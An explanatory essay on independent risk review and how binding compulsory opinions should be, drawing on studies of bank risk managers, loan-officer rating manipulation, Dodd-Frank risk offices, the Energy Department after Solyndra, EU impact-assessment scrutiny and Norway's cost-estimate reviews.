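Berg points out that reducing defaults isn't an end in itself for a bank. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 50 of them would default. A good loan earns the bank $4,000 over its life, and a default costs it $30,000 after it sells the home. If the bank lends to everyone, it makes 950 × $4,000 − 50 × $30,000 = $2.3 million.

Now suppose risk managers refuse 200 applicants and halve the default rate to 2.5% among the remaining 800. That leaves 20 defaults, so 30 of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted and 170 would have repaid. The bank saves 30 × $30,000 = $900,000 and gives up 170 × $4,000 = $680,000. It gains $220,000 before paying the risk managers.

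If the risk managers are less discerning, they may have to refuse a third of the applicants to achieve the same halving, turning away about 33 bad loans and 300 good ones. The bank saves $1 million but gives up $1.2 million, leaving it $200,000 worse off with the same default rate.

If *p* is the original default rate and *r* is the share of applicants refused, halving the default rate raises profit only when a default costs more than 2*r* / (*p*(1 + *r*)) − 1 times the profit on a good loan. With *p* at 5%, this multiple is 5.7 if the bank refuses a fifth of applicants and 9 if it refuses a third. With *p* at 1%, it is over 32 even if the bank refuses only a fifth. This is a good reason to send only the riskier applications for review, as Berg's bank did.

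The share of applications refused is also the weak point in Berg's own estimate of whether the bank gained. He uses default rates of 5% without review and 2.5% with it to conclude that 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted within two years. But his formula assumes that risk managers refused a third of applications, which gives 10%. A refusal rate of a fifth would give 15%, and it fits the 80% approval rate better.

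Even the lower figure probably justifies the refusals. A 10% default rate over two years is about 5% a year, and the bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on a typical yellow loan that defaulted. It would therefore have lost roughly 1.5% a year on the refused loans, against an average margin of about 1%. The difference is fairly small, and a lender with higher margins might have done well to accept some of these loans.

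The calculation is harder for a public lender, because when it refuses a sound project such as the battery factory, the public also loses any benefits the technology might have led to.

### Typing until the loan passes

Since ratings decide so much, a bank might try to do without human judgement and let software decide. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank that did this. The software rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off, and the loan officer could not overrule it. But the loan officer typed in the data, and could change it and try again.

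In one application for a loan of €4,000, the loan officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating came out as 12, one notch too poor to pass. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing 11. The officer then seems to have had second thoughts, and withdrew the application and corrected the debts to €19,000, which failed again. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

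Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary, based on the loans they made and not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting a loan over the cut-off was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving a passing rating by one notch. After January 2009, when the cut-off was 11, officers made an average of 1.93 rating attempts on applications first rated 11 and 2.76 on those first rated 12. Before that, when the cut-off was 14, the number of attempts jumped between 14 and 15.

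Some repeated attempts may correct typing mistakes, which should make a rating more accurate. However, Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and that the change between the first and last ratings added nothing useful. Among loans that only just passed under the older cut-off, 7.09% defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, compared with 12.15% if the officer had made more. Under the newer cut-off, the figures were 7.83% and 10.11%. At better ratings, where officers had little to gain by cheating, the gap was not significant.

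*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, puts the cost at 1.5 percentage points of the bank's return on equity. It also finds that manipulation was widespread, and that officers with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

This bank had a risk department, which checked a random sample of the paperwork after the bank had made the loans. But the official systems kept only the last attempt, so a checker would see debts of €10,000 and none of the earlier attempts. A separate system recorded every attempt, but most loan officers did not know about it and the risk department rarely used it. The department was failing the third test, on what an assessor can see, even though the bank's own computers held the evidence. Also reading the rejected attempts would have taken almost no extra work.

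### A risk office because the law says so

These studies concern people who check individual loans. Legislators more often require an organisation to have a risk office and leave the details to it. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, did this for American banks. Publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee of board members, and the rules under the Act required those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. (In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion.)

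Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the law as a natural experiment. Of the 52 banks they identified above the $10 billion threshold, 38 already had a risk committee when the law passed and 14 did not. Above $50 billion, 19 banks already had a chief risk officer and 4 did not. If risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to create them than at those that already had them. The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

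Risk fell in both groups, but the banks that had to add a committee improved no more than the others. Committees also made no significant difference when the economists compared banks just above and just below $10 billion. The banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer became riskier relative to the comparison group, by 23% of the typical level. However, that estimate is based on four banks, and the effect disappeared when the economists left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. They could not compare banks just above and just below $50 billion because there were too few of that size.

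The economists later extended the data to 2018 and added more measures of risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports 120 versions of the analysis. The required office was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the remaining 83%. If the economists used the usual 5% test, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so there is almost no sign of a benefit. The 14% is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because 120 analyses of the same few banks will tend to err in the same direction. The economists themselves conclude only that the offices had no significant effect.

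Finding no effect with 14 banks does not show that there was none. Interest rates, the housing market and much else affect a bank's share price, and could easily hide a modest improvement in risk control. The comparison group's share prices had also become more volatile during the crisis, so they had further to settle afterwards, which could hide an improvement at the other banks.

Still, there are good reasons for a compulsory office to achieve less than Berg's risk managers, whose approval each risky loan application needed. A board committee that meets once a quarter, the legal minimum, sees summaries of decisions that other people have already made. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that a bank can also comply by hiring someone and giving them no power. Another possible explanation is that closer attention to risk led some banks to take less of it and others, finding that they had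 been too cautious, to take more.

The sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, whom Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, found that banks that hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more derivatives. They attribute this to "moral licensing", meaning that bankers felt freer to take risks because managing risk was now someone else's job.

### Title and status

By contrast, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that banks with strong risk departments came through the financial crisis in better shape. They studied 72 American companies that owned banks and held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007. They scored each company on six points:

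- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for the sample

Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. They also had less "tail risk", the average fall in the share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. The link between scores and tail risk held from 1995 to 2010, including when the researchers compared each company with itself in earlier years.

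This is a correlation, and a cautious company might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans without the officer causing the better lending. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence supports this explanation. Companies that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments in the years that followed and did not strengthen them any more than others did, which looks more like a lasting difference in culture than a response to the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole link, but they admit that the effect of risk departments is very hard to separate from that of culture. Before adjustment for size and other differences, companies with above-median scores had significantly lower tail risk on average, but the correlation between the score and tail risk was not statistically significant.

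If the link is at least partly causal, it need not contradict the Dodd-Frank result. By Ellul and Yerramilli's definition, the companies had a chief risk officer in about 81% of cases, and all of them had one by 2008. That person was among the five best-paid executives in only about 21% of cases. A company could therefore have the title Dodd-Frank required without giving the officer high status. The law also required the risk officer to report directly to the chief executive and the committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether this happened, so they counted anyone with "risk" in their title.

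Other studies of whether banks have these offices have mostly found little effect. Bank Director's *A Frightening Twist on Risk* (2021) describes a paper by American finance professors that also suggests risk committees don't reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite one exception, which concerns the second test. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference.

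### The Energy Department after Solyndra

Solyndra's failure gave the US government a reason to build an independent risk team. Herbert Allison, who led the review of the Energy Department's loans, had 60 days and was told to look forward, so he left out Solyndra. His *Report of the Independent Consultant's Review* (2012) points out that the Loan Programs Office arranged the loans and also housed the credit and compliance staff who were supposed to check them.

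Allison advised the department to appoint a chief risk officer and move these staff into a separate unit, with its own line to senior officials. The loan office would need the chief risk officer's agreement before it took any significant risk decision. He also asked the department to settle two policy questions that the law had left vague: what counted as a "reasonable prospect of repayment", and how to balance policy goals against financial ones. Without answers, a risk officer would have had to set the standard as well as apply it.

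His team also repeated the department's estimates of how much it would lose, which is a rare chance to compare insiders with outsiders on the same loans. In *Testimony of Herbert M. Allison on the Independent Consultant's Review* (2012), he gave the figures for 30 loans and guarantees worth almost $24 billion:

| Type of borrower | Department's estimate of loss | Allison's estimate of loss |
|---|---|---|
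| Power projects with a utility as guaranteed customer | $1,551 million | $1,696 million |
| Solar manufacturers, biofuel plants and new car makers | $640 million | $820 million |
| Ford and Nissan | $753 million | $166 million |
| Total | $2.9 billion | $2.7 billion |

The department's estimate of total losses was slightly higher than Allison's, but the totals were close only because large disagreements cancelled out. Allison's team expected much smaller losses on Ford and 28% higher losses on the young companies, the group to which Solyndra had belonged. The department may have judged its start-ups too favourably, or the two may have honestly disagreed about projects that had no precedent. Allison warned that no model could reliably predict the eventual loss. His team had also relied on readily available information, much of it from the department, so the two estimates were not fully independent.

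It is doubtful that a chief risk officer would have saved the $535 million. An officer whose approval was required could have stopped the guarantee, which the White House budget office could not do. But the officer would have relied on the same misleading account of Solyndra's prices and might have approved the guarantee.

The Department of Energy took some of Allison's advice. *Implementation of Recommendations from the January 2012 Independent Consultant's Review* (2014), by the department's Office of Inspector General, did not uphold a complaint that the department had ignored him. The department had created a Risk Management Division and hired an experienced person to run it, but had not given that person the direct line to the Deputy Secretary that Allison wanted. Officials said such a line would not be effective and similar agencies had none. The inspector general accepted this explanation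 after checking with two of those agencies, the Small Business Administration and the Export-Import Bank.

This is a weak argument, since a common arrangement can still be bad. In January 2013 the White House budget office told agencies with loan programmes that risk staff should have clear reporting lines to senior officials and enough independence to raise problems that programme managers had missed.

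The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General also found a conflict of interest that Allison had not mentioned. The department's Risk Committee reviewed the risk of existing loans, which the Portfolio Management Division monitored and presented to it. The head of that division voted on the committee and could also accept or decline its recommendations, so in effect he could judge his own division's work. The inspector general found no sign that this had caused harm, and the department removed him from the committee. The department had already avoided this conflict on the committee that vetted new loans.

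The department also had no formal process for settling professional disagreements between the risk division and the other divisions, although the risk division's duties included checking them. If a risk analyst thought a loan was in trouble and the loan's manager did not, there was no rule for who would decide, or for whether anyone more senior would be told that they disagreed.

More than two years after Allison's report, the department had completed work on 4 of his 12 recommendations by the inspector general's count, or 6 by its own. It had no written plan for carrying them out. Officials explained that the law requires the department to track recommendations from its inspector general and from GAO, but not those from an independent review. Recommendations from an outside adviser who passes all four tests can therefore still go untracked.

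### One launch at a time

The engineer with the cracked valve also needs a way to settle disagreements before Friday. If the programme manager's staff think the crack is harmless, the head of the agency should hear both views from the people who hold them. But the evidence from lending only partly applies to spaceflight.

A missed risk costs far more relative to a false alarm in spaceflight than in lending. In the mortgage example, a default cost 7.5 times as much as a good loan earned. Suppose that holding a launch for a month costs $20 million and that the agency values the crew and their capsule at $4 billion. A disaster then costs 200 times as much as a delay, so an engineer who holds launches 200 times breaks even if she prevents one disaster, even if the other 199 holds were unnecessary. But the programme manager has to deal with every delay and may never see a disaster, so he is likely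 to think of her as a nuisance.

Berg's bank had an understanding that risk managers would approve a certain share of loans, which would be dangerous to copy in spaceflight. It did little harm at the bank because there were always plenty of sound applications among the hundreds submitted. But an engineer who reviews five launches a year and has to approve four of them may find cracked valves in two, and would then have to approve one of the faulty launches.

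The agency also could not tell from its accidents whether she was doing any good. Suppose the true chance of losing a capsule is 2% per launch and independent review halves it to 1%, similar to the effect Berg measured. A researcher would need about 2,300 launches with review and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five launches a year, that would take 920 years. Berg, by contrast, had more than 31,000 loans from a single bank in less than four years.

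An agency in this position has to check the process instead. It can go through the files of past launches, list every serious objection an engineer put in writing, and find out whether the person who made the final decision knew of it at the time. A few dozen launches might be enough to show that objections regularly fail to get past the programme manager. The files will not contain objections engineers kept to themselves, so someone also has to ask the engineers in confidence, preferably someone who doesn't decide their next posting.

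## Compulsory opinions and how far they bind

The head of the space agency may be free to launch even if the engineer's objection to the cracked valve reaches him, depending on how much force the agency's rules give her opinion. To illustrate five degrees of force, suppose the lender's risk team thinks the board should refuse the battery guarantee.

- If the opinion is optional, it exists only because the board chose to ask for it.
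- If it is advisory, the board must have it before voting but may ignore it.
- If there is a duty to reply, the board may still approve the guarantee, but must explain in writing why it disagrees.
- If the opinion is suspensive, the board cannot approve until the company has revised its proposal and the team has looked at it again.
- If the team has a veto, its objection ends the matter.

A more binding opinion gives the team more influence, but it usually adds delay and gives the company more reason to pressure the team. It also changes who is accountable. If a loan goes bad, a board that overruled the team's advice has to take the blame, but a board that needed the team's consent can say that the experts approved it.

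### Asking for advice

Optional opinions can fail because nobody asks for them. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the member states amend and adopt EU laws. In 2017 the member states' ambassadors set up a way to commission outside assessments of the Council's own major amendments. According to the Council's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026), no one has ever requested one. Negotiators who suspect that their amendment would do badly have the least reason to ask for an assessment.

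An advisory opinion removes that choice. At the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, a risk department gives the management committee an independent opinion on the credit and climate risk of every proposed loan and recommends changes to the loan's structure. The department grades each loan by expected loss, as in the battery example, and the committee uses the grade as a general guide to whether the loan is acceptable. The grade also helps determine how much the bank sets aside against losses, so a poor grade has a cost even if the loan goes ahead, as the White House budget office's score did for Solyndra.

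The United States uses advisory opinions to screen foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It has nine voting members, led by the Treasury Secretary. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, sits on it without a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that the agencies produce a threat assessment for every deal that companies notify to the committee, but take no view on the outcome. For example, an analyst might report that a buyer has close ties to a foreign army, and the committee would then decide whether that matters if the business makes tractor parts.

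This separates assessment from policy unusually clearly. It also gives investors less reason to lobby the analysts, although the analysts still have to decide what counts as a threat.

Writing an opinion on every case takes a lot of staff time. When Congress reformed the system in *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018*, it quoted a GAO warning that CFIUS might be unable to address threats unless it better understood its staffing needs. Before that reform, the law required a "thorough analysis" of any threat from any covered deal, according to the statute notes on CustomsMobile. Freshfields describes two forms of assessment, a full one and a shorter memorandum of basic information. The shorter form saves time, but someone has to judge that a deal is simple before anyone has studied it closely.

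Decision-makers can also collect advisory opinions without learning much from them. Sweden's Better Regulation Council reviews the assessments that authorities write for new rules. Its *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) records 252 opinions in 2025, the most it has ever issued. The council found only 41% of the assessments acceptable, compared with around 60% in recent years. Stricter marking or a harder set of proposals could explain some of the fall. The council hopes to improve the assessments by seeing drafts earlier and being able to ask authorities to resubmit deficient ones, which would make its opinions closer to suspensive.

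### A duty to reply

A required reply takes little time to write and leaves a record. If the battery company later defaults, parliament can read why the board thought its risk team was wrong. This rule could have helped the Energy Department, which had no formal way to settle such disagreements.

This duty is weak because a vague reply can satisfy it. EU law gives an institution three months to respond when the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, finds maladministration. In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how the European Commission had prepared several urgent laws. The Commission replied in February 2026 and agreed to much of what she asked. But in her *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she found that the Commission had described its plans only in general terms,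 often without concrete commitments. She closed the cases anyway and will judge the new rules once the Commission has applied them.

Her finding came after the proposals, so the reply could not have changed them. A lender could make the duty more useful by requiring the board to answer each of the risk team's points before it votes, and by letting the team comment on the answers.

### Sending a proposal back

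The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, part of the European Commission, can give a suspensive opinion. It reviews the Commission's impact assessments, which estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of a planned law and compare it with alternatives. According to the Commission, a department that receives a negative opinion has to revise its assessment and resubmit it before going further. After two negative opinions, the commissioners, who are politicians, can still overrule the Board, but only if a designated Vice-President takes responsibility for asking them to decide whether to go ahead.

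The Commission told the European Ombudsman that the Board judges only the quality of an assessment, not whether the policy is politically advisable. A careless assessment therefore delays even a good law, and a bad law can pass if its assessment is thorough. This restriction keeps the Board out of policy but makes it a rather indirect defence against bad laws.

A failed assessment can cause a significant delay. When the assessment for revised EU rules on fans failed, the trade association Eurovent told its members that the Commission wanted their input by 18 July and hoped to resubmit in September. The delay would be about two months for a fairly narrow regulation, not counting the Board's second review.

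A proposal can proceed after a second opinion even if the Regulatory Scrutiny Board still has criticisms. The Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* records one such middle verdict, "positive with reservations". The employers' group BusinessEurope (2026) complains that the Board has reported the same critical problems in its annual reports for years, such as poor definitions of the problem a law should solve. This may mean that departments don't learn, but it may also mean that the Board keeps catching the same mistakes in new drafts and getting them corrected. A researcher would have to compare the drafts with the final versions to find out. BusinessEurope also has a stake, since it wants the Board's scrutiny to stop regulations it considers disproportionate.

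The power to delay a law also makes the Board worth lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) quotes an earlier finding by the Ombudsman that the Board has "a significant influence on the course and outcomes" of the Commission's decisions on legislation. A company that opposes a law can delay it for months by persuading the Board that the department has underestimated the law's costs.

The Board's opinions on evaluations of existing laws have much less force, because a department may publish an evaluation despite a negative opinion. Comparing how departments respond to the two kinds of opinion is therefore one way to measure the effect of suspension. If departments correct many more faults in impact assessments than in evaluations, the threat of delay is probably the reason, although departments may also care more about new laws than old ones.

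### Refusing outright

InvestEU is an EU programme that guarantees investments by the European Investment Bank and other public lenders. A committee of outside experts must approve each use of the guarantee (InvestEU, *Investment Committee*). A project that the committee rejects does not get the guarantee, but its backers can look for other funding.

In 2021, the European Commission appointed 12 experts to InvestEU's investment committee for four years, according to Agence Europe's *InvestEU, European Commission appoints an investment committee*. A separate Steering Board sets the programme's strategy and adopts its method for assessing risk, and the Commission checks whether proposals comply with EU law and policy. In principle, this separates the experts well from the people who set policy.

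The separation from the proposers is less complete. InvestEU's Steering Board has four representatives from the Commission, three from the European Investment Bank's group and two from the other lenders, plus a non-voting expert. The lenders that propose projects therefore hold five of the nine votes on the body that adopts the risk method and that recommended the 12 experts. This is less worrying than if private companies held those seats, because the lenders are mostly public institutions, but they still want their projects approved.

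The committee's power to refuse is absolute, but it has to decide on the basis of the lender's own investigation, which the lender summarises in a scoreboard and a request form. The risk managers Berg studied, who could veto riskier mortgages, had the same problem on a smaller scale.

A veto also makes it harder to keep assessment separate from policy. The battery lender's risk team can advise that a loan has a 25% chance of default without deciding whether new technology is worth that risk. If the team can block the loan, it has to weigh the benefits too, or it will refuse risky projects that the public would have wanted. The InvestEU committee considers benefits, including whether a project needs public support and whether it will attract private investment, so it is as much a decision-maker as an assessor. Outside audits of AI models are generally not binding, so their auditors have not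 yet faced this choice.

### Norway's second estimate

Norway's reviewers only advise, but researchers have measured what happened after the government introduced them. According to *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015), the scheme followed a series of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group found that 8 of 11 large projects had gone over budget. From 2000, outside consultants had to review every state project estimated to cost at least 500 million Norwegian kroner, then about €60 million. The government raised the threshold to 750 million kroner in 2011. Oil investments and projects by state-owned companies are exempt.

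The original review, known as QA2, takes place after an agency has planned a project and before Parliament votes on the money. By then the agency may have spent years on one design. In 2005 the government added an earlier review, QA1, which takes place before the Cabinet decides which concept to develop. If a town needs a way across a fjord, the consultants can ask at QA1 whether a ferry would be better value than a tunnel. At QA2 they mostly ask what the tunnel will cost and how the agency should manage the project.

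The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants through a competition and rejects any who have already worked on the project. The agency must give the chosen consultants its basic cost estimate, a management plan and at least two possible contract strategies. They then make their own cost estimate, including how uncertain it is.

Suppose the consultants think the tunnel has a 50% chance of costing less than 1 billion kroner and an 85% chance of costing less than 1.2 billion. Parliament would normally approve a budget slightly below 1.2 billion, on the assumption that the agency could drop some features if money ran short. The agency would have to aim for 1 billion and get the ministry's consent to spend more, which makes it harder to treat the reserve as extra spending money. Parliament can ignore the consultants' figures, but it would know what they were.

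### Did the reviews reduce overruns?

Odeck and colleagues compared large road projects whose costs the agency estimated before the scheme began (1993 to 1999) with those whose costs it estimated afterwards (from 2000 onwards).

| | Before the scheme | Under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average final cost | 13% over budget | 11% under budget |
| Share of projects over budget | 72% | 27% |
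| Largest overrun | 71% | 20% |

The change is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Odeck and colleagues concluded that the agency's estimates had not become more accurate, because the average error had gone from a 13% underestimate to an 11% overestimate. They think the agency now inflates its estimates to avoid overruns.

That conclusion seems too harsh. The researchers measured costs against the budget that had an 85% chance of being enough. Even if the agency had calculated it perfectly, we would expect three or four of the 22 projects to go over. Six did, so the budgets may have been slightly too small, but chance could easily explain the difference. An earlier study that Odeck and colleagues cite covered 40 projects of various kinds and found that 32, or 80%, stayed within Parliament's budget, close to the intended 85%.

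The same problem affects their comparison of the agency with the consultants. On average, projects cost 11% less than the agency had estimated and 3% less than the consultants had. Odeck and colleagues therefore call the consultants more accurate, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. If the consultants also meant their figure to have an 85% chance of being enough, it was probably too low.

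The agency still has a motive to ask for too much money, because overruns cause scandals and underruns rarely do. When Parliament reserves money for one road, it cannot spend that money on another.

It is harder to know whether the reviews caused the improvement. The scheme covered every large road project from 2000, so there was no group of similar projects without a review. Other things might have helped. The Public Roads Administration was under pressure from the national auditor over its costs, and it also went through a reorganisation. Odeck's *Do cost overruns of road projects improve after reorganization?* examines the effect of that reorganisation on overruns. If budgets before 2000 had smaller reserves, some of the improvement would have come from budgeting more money.

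Odeck and colleagues used smaller projects as a partial check. Average overruns stayed at about 11% for projects under 50 million kroner and about 7% for those between 50 and 100 million, so the agency had not improved on projects of every size. For all projects above 100 million, the average went from 9% over budget to 4% under.

Most of the projects above 100 million kroner were too small for a compulsory review. Subtracting the reviewed group from the total suggests that these smaller projects went from about 7% over budget to about 1.5% over, an improvement of roughly 6 percentage points. The largest projects improved by 24 points, which leaves about 18 that the reviews might explain. This estimate is rough because the published numbers are not quite consistent. The biggest underrun among all projects above 100 million is given as 39%, but the largest projects, which should be part of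 that group, include one with an underrun of 47%.

Odeck and colleagues think the reviews also improved the unreviewed projects, because the agency used the same estimating process for them. In that case, 18 points understates the effect. The figure would be too high, however, if the reorganisation mainly helped the largest projects.

The choice of projects may also make the scheme look better than it is. The researchers included only completed projects with final accounts. A troubled road project planned in 2010 might still have been unfinished when they collected the data, whereas one from 1995 would have had time to finish. An agency could also keep an estimate just under 500 million kroner to avoid a review, much as loan officers changed their entries to get a loan past the cut-off. An unusually large number of estimates just below the threshold would suggest this.

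The higher threshold from 2011 offers a better test. Projects between 500 and 750 million kroner needed a review before the change but not after it, so a researcher could check whether their overruns increased relative to those of larger projects. With only about four large road projects a year, collecting enough data would take a long time.

A later paper, *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), uses data from 96 Norwegian government projects and concludes that better estimating methods combined with outside review can significantly reduce overruns. The larger sample is reassuring, but because the two measures were combined, it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the reviewers' independence. An agency that learned to estimate a range of costs might do nearly as well without outside review.

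On balance, the reviews probably reduced overruns. That does not show that they led Norway to build better roads, because an unneeded road can still be built under budget. QA1 is supposed to identify such projects, and Odeck and colleagues recommend that future research look at long-term benefits as well as costs.

### What an opinion is worth

A review is useful when it finds bad projects and the decision-maker acts on its findings. The government has to weigh this benefit against the delays that reviews cause and the good projects it drops because of false alarms.

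Suppose a government considers 100 projects. Twenty are bad, and each would lose the public $100 million. The other 80 are good, and each would bring a net benefit of $40 million. Reviewers object to 60% of the bad projects and 10% of the good ones. Ministers drop half the projects reviewers object to. Every review causes a delay that costs $2 million.

- Ministers drop 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6 bad projects, which saves $600 million.
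- They also drop 80 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 good projects, which loses $160 million.
- The delays cost 100 × $2 million = $200 million.

The reviews are therefore worth $240 million, or $2.4 million a project. Their value in millions of dollars is 880*h* − 200, where *h* is the share of objections that ministers heed, so the reviews lose money if that share is below about 23%.

A suspensive opinion would delay the 20 projects that the reviewers object to. If each delay cost another $5 million, the total would be $100 million. This would be worth paying if the suspensive effect raised the share of objections that ministers heed from 50% to at least 62%.

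A veto raises that share to 100%, which increases the value to $680 million if nothing else changes. But proposers would then have much more reason to lobby the reviewers or withhold bad news from them. If the reviewers caught only 30% of bad projects as a result, the veto would be worth $80 million, a third as much as the original advice.

This calculation leaves out the benefit from projects that proposers improve or abandon because they expect a review, which could be larger than all the other benefits. Norway's road agency may have taken more care with its estimates for this reason, and Berg's loan officers may have done the same with their applications. So a low number of objections does not prove that a review is useless. The government also won't know the true detection rate, but it can estimate the rate by giving reviewers old projects whose results the reviewers don't know.

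### Proposals that skip the opinion

Sometimes a government should skip the review. If waiting would cost $20 million in an emergency, it makes no sense to order a review that would save an expected $4.4 million before the cost of delay. But proposers who fear a negative opinion have the best reason to say that their project is urgent. In the example, it matters a great deal which 30 projects escape review:

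| Projects that skip the review | Bad projects still reviewed | Good projects still reviewed | Value of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | $240 million |
| 30 chosen at random | 14 | 56 | $168 million |
| 15 bad and 15 good | 5 | 65 | −$120 million |

In the last case, the reviewers are as skilled as before and ministers listen just as often. The reviews lose money because most of the bad projects have gone elsewhere, while the good ones still face delays and false alarms.

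The EU had many exemptions from impact assessment in 2025. The Commission made 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's usual way of passing laws, and the Council of the European Union counted impact assessments for only 38. Another 43 came with a staff working document instead, which the Commission may publish up to three months after the proposal. The Commission attributed the high number of exemptions mainly to proposals for simplifying EU law, which it considered politically urgent. These included ten "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once, and none had an impact assessment for the Regulatory Scrutiny Board to review.

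Many proposals are too minor to need an assessment, so the overall share of 33% is less alarming than it looks. It is also higher than the 15% recorded in 2024, though lower than the average of 47% since 2014. The proposals in the Commission's work programmes are a better measure, because they should normally have an assessment. Of the 48 such proposals in 2025, 23 had one and another 23 had the substitute document.

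The courts are unlikely to prevent this. In a case brought by Amazon, the EU's General Court observed in November 2025 that legislators do not always need an impact assessment and that an assessment does not bind them.

The European Ombudsman investigated three exemptions, for proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission's rules allowed exemptions for urgency but did not define it. The Commission had relied on its leaders' changing priorities in one case, geopolitical trends in another and protests over EU policies in the third. The Ombudsman concluded that, on such a broad reading, any situation could be urgent if the leadership decided it was. The requests for exemption came from the top of the Commission, not from the departments doing the work. Other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability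 proposal.

Her finding of maladministration concerned the procedure, so it does not show that the three proposals were bad. Without an impact assessment, it is hard to tell whether they were. RegWatchEurope's *RWE omnibus project* warns that departing from the usual process could have unintended effects that work against the packages' aims. It recommends that the EU always carry out an impact assessment and define urgency more strictly.

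The Commission can reply that delay is expensive. *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (European Commission, 2026) estimates that the omnibus packages and other simplification proposals will save businesses and administrations at least €15 billion on a recurring basis. If that means €15 billion a year, delaying all of them by three months would cost €3.75 billion. This is a serious argument, but the savings figure comes from the Commission, which proposed the measures, and an impact assessment should test figures like this.

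The Commission changed its approach in April 2026. It now intends, where feasible, to prepare an impact assessment for urgent proposals with significant effects, and the Board will review it. For these proposals, and for more limited changes to existing laws, the Board will make recommendations instead of giving a positive or negative opinion. Major proposals will still get a full opinion. More proposals should therefore get a review, but many reviews will have less force.

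This could be a good trade. If the 100 projects in the example were all reviewed but ministers heeded only 30% of objections, the reviews would be worth $64 million. That is much less than the original $240 million, but far better than the $120 million loss that occurs because half the exempt projects are bad.

The new approach still allows the Commission to skip the assessment in exceptional circumstances and publish an analysis up to three months later. This may help the European Parliament and the Council if they are still debating the law. In Britain, Parliament passed an emergency law on the steel industry in April 2025, but the government was slow to submit its impact assessment. The Regulatory Policy Committee, the independent body that reviews such assessments, did not return its opinion, *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill* (2025), until 8 December, too late to affect Parliament's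 original vote.

The EU's test for urgency also remains loose, because it includes a "political context creating a need for urgent action". Anjinho called this too vague. The organisations that had complained to her also pointed out that the commissioner who grants exemptions may be responsible for the proposal that needs one, and that the rules name nobody else to decide in that case. The Commission could let the Regulatory Scrutiny Board decide instead. The Board would have no stake in the answer, and it should be able to judge within a few days whether a two-month delay would do serious harm.

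## Conflicts of interest when the audited party pays

A compulsory opinion is of little use if the person giving it has a financial reason to get it wrong. Many laws require a company to have an audit but let the company choose and pay the auditor. For example, companies hire the accountants who check their accounts, and factories hire the engineers who measure their pollution.

Suppose the battery company has built its factory, and the law requires a yearly audit of the solvents it releases into a river. The company gets quotes from three audit firms and rules out the one that failed another plant last year. The other two compete on price, and they can save money by taking fewer samples because the company only wants a pass. The company hires the cheaper one. If the samples show too much solvent, the firm can say so and probably lose next year's contract, or it can report a figure just under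 the limit and keep the client. Other plants will hear which it did. These incentives can produce false reports even if nobody offers a bribe.

### When an honest report pays

An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly if the expected penalty for a false report is greater than the value of keeping the client. This means *c* × *L* > *V*, where *c* is the chance that someone catches the false report, *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens, and *V* is the future profit it would lose by reporting honestly.

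Suppose the audit firm expects $10 million in future profits, 10% of them from the battery company, so *V* is $1 million. A $500,000 fine would not deter the firm from lying, even if it were certain to be caught. Losing its licence would cost the firm the whole $10 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the firm still gains by lying, but at 20% the expected penalty rises to $2 million and the firm does better by being honest.

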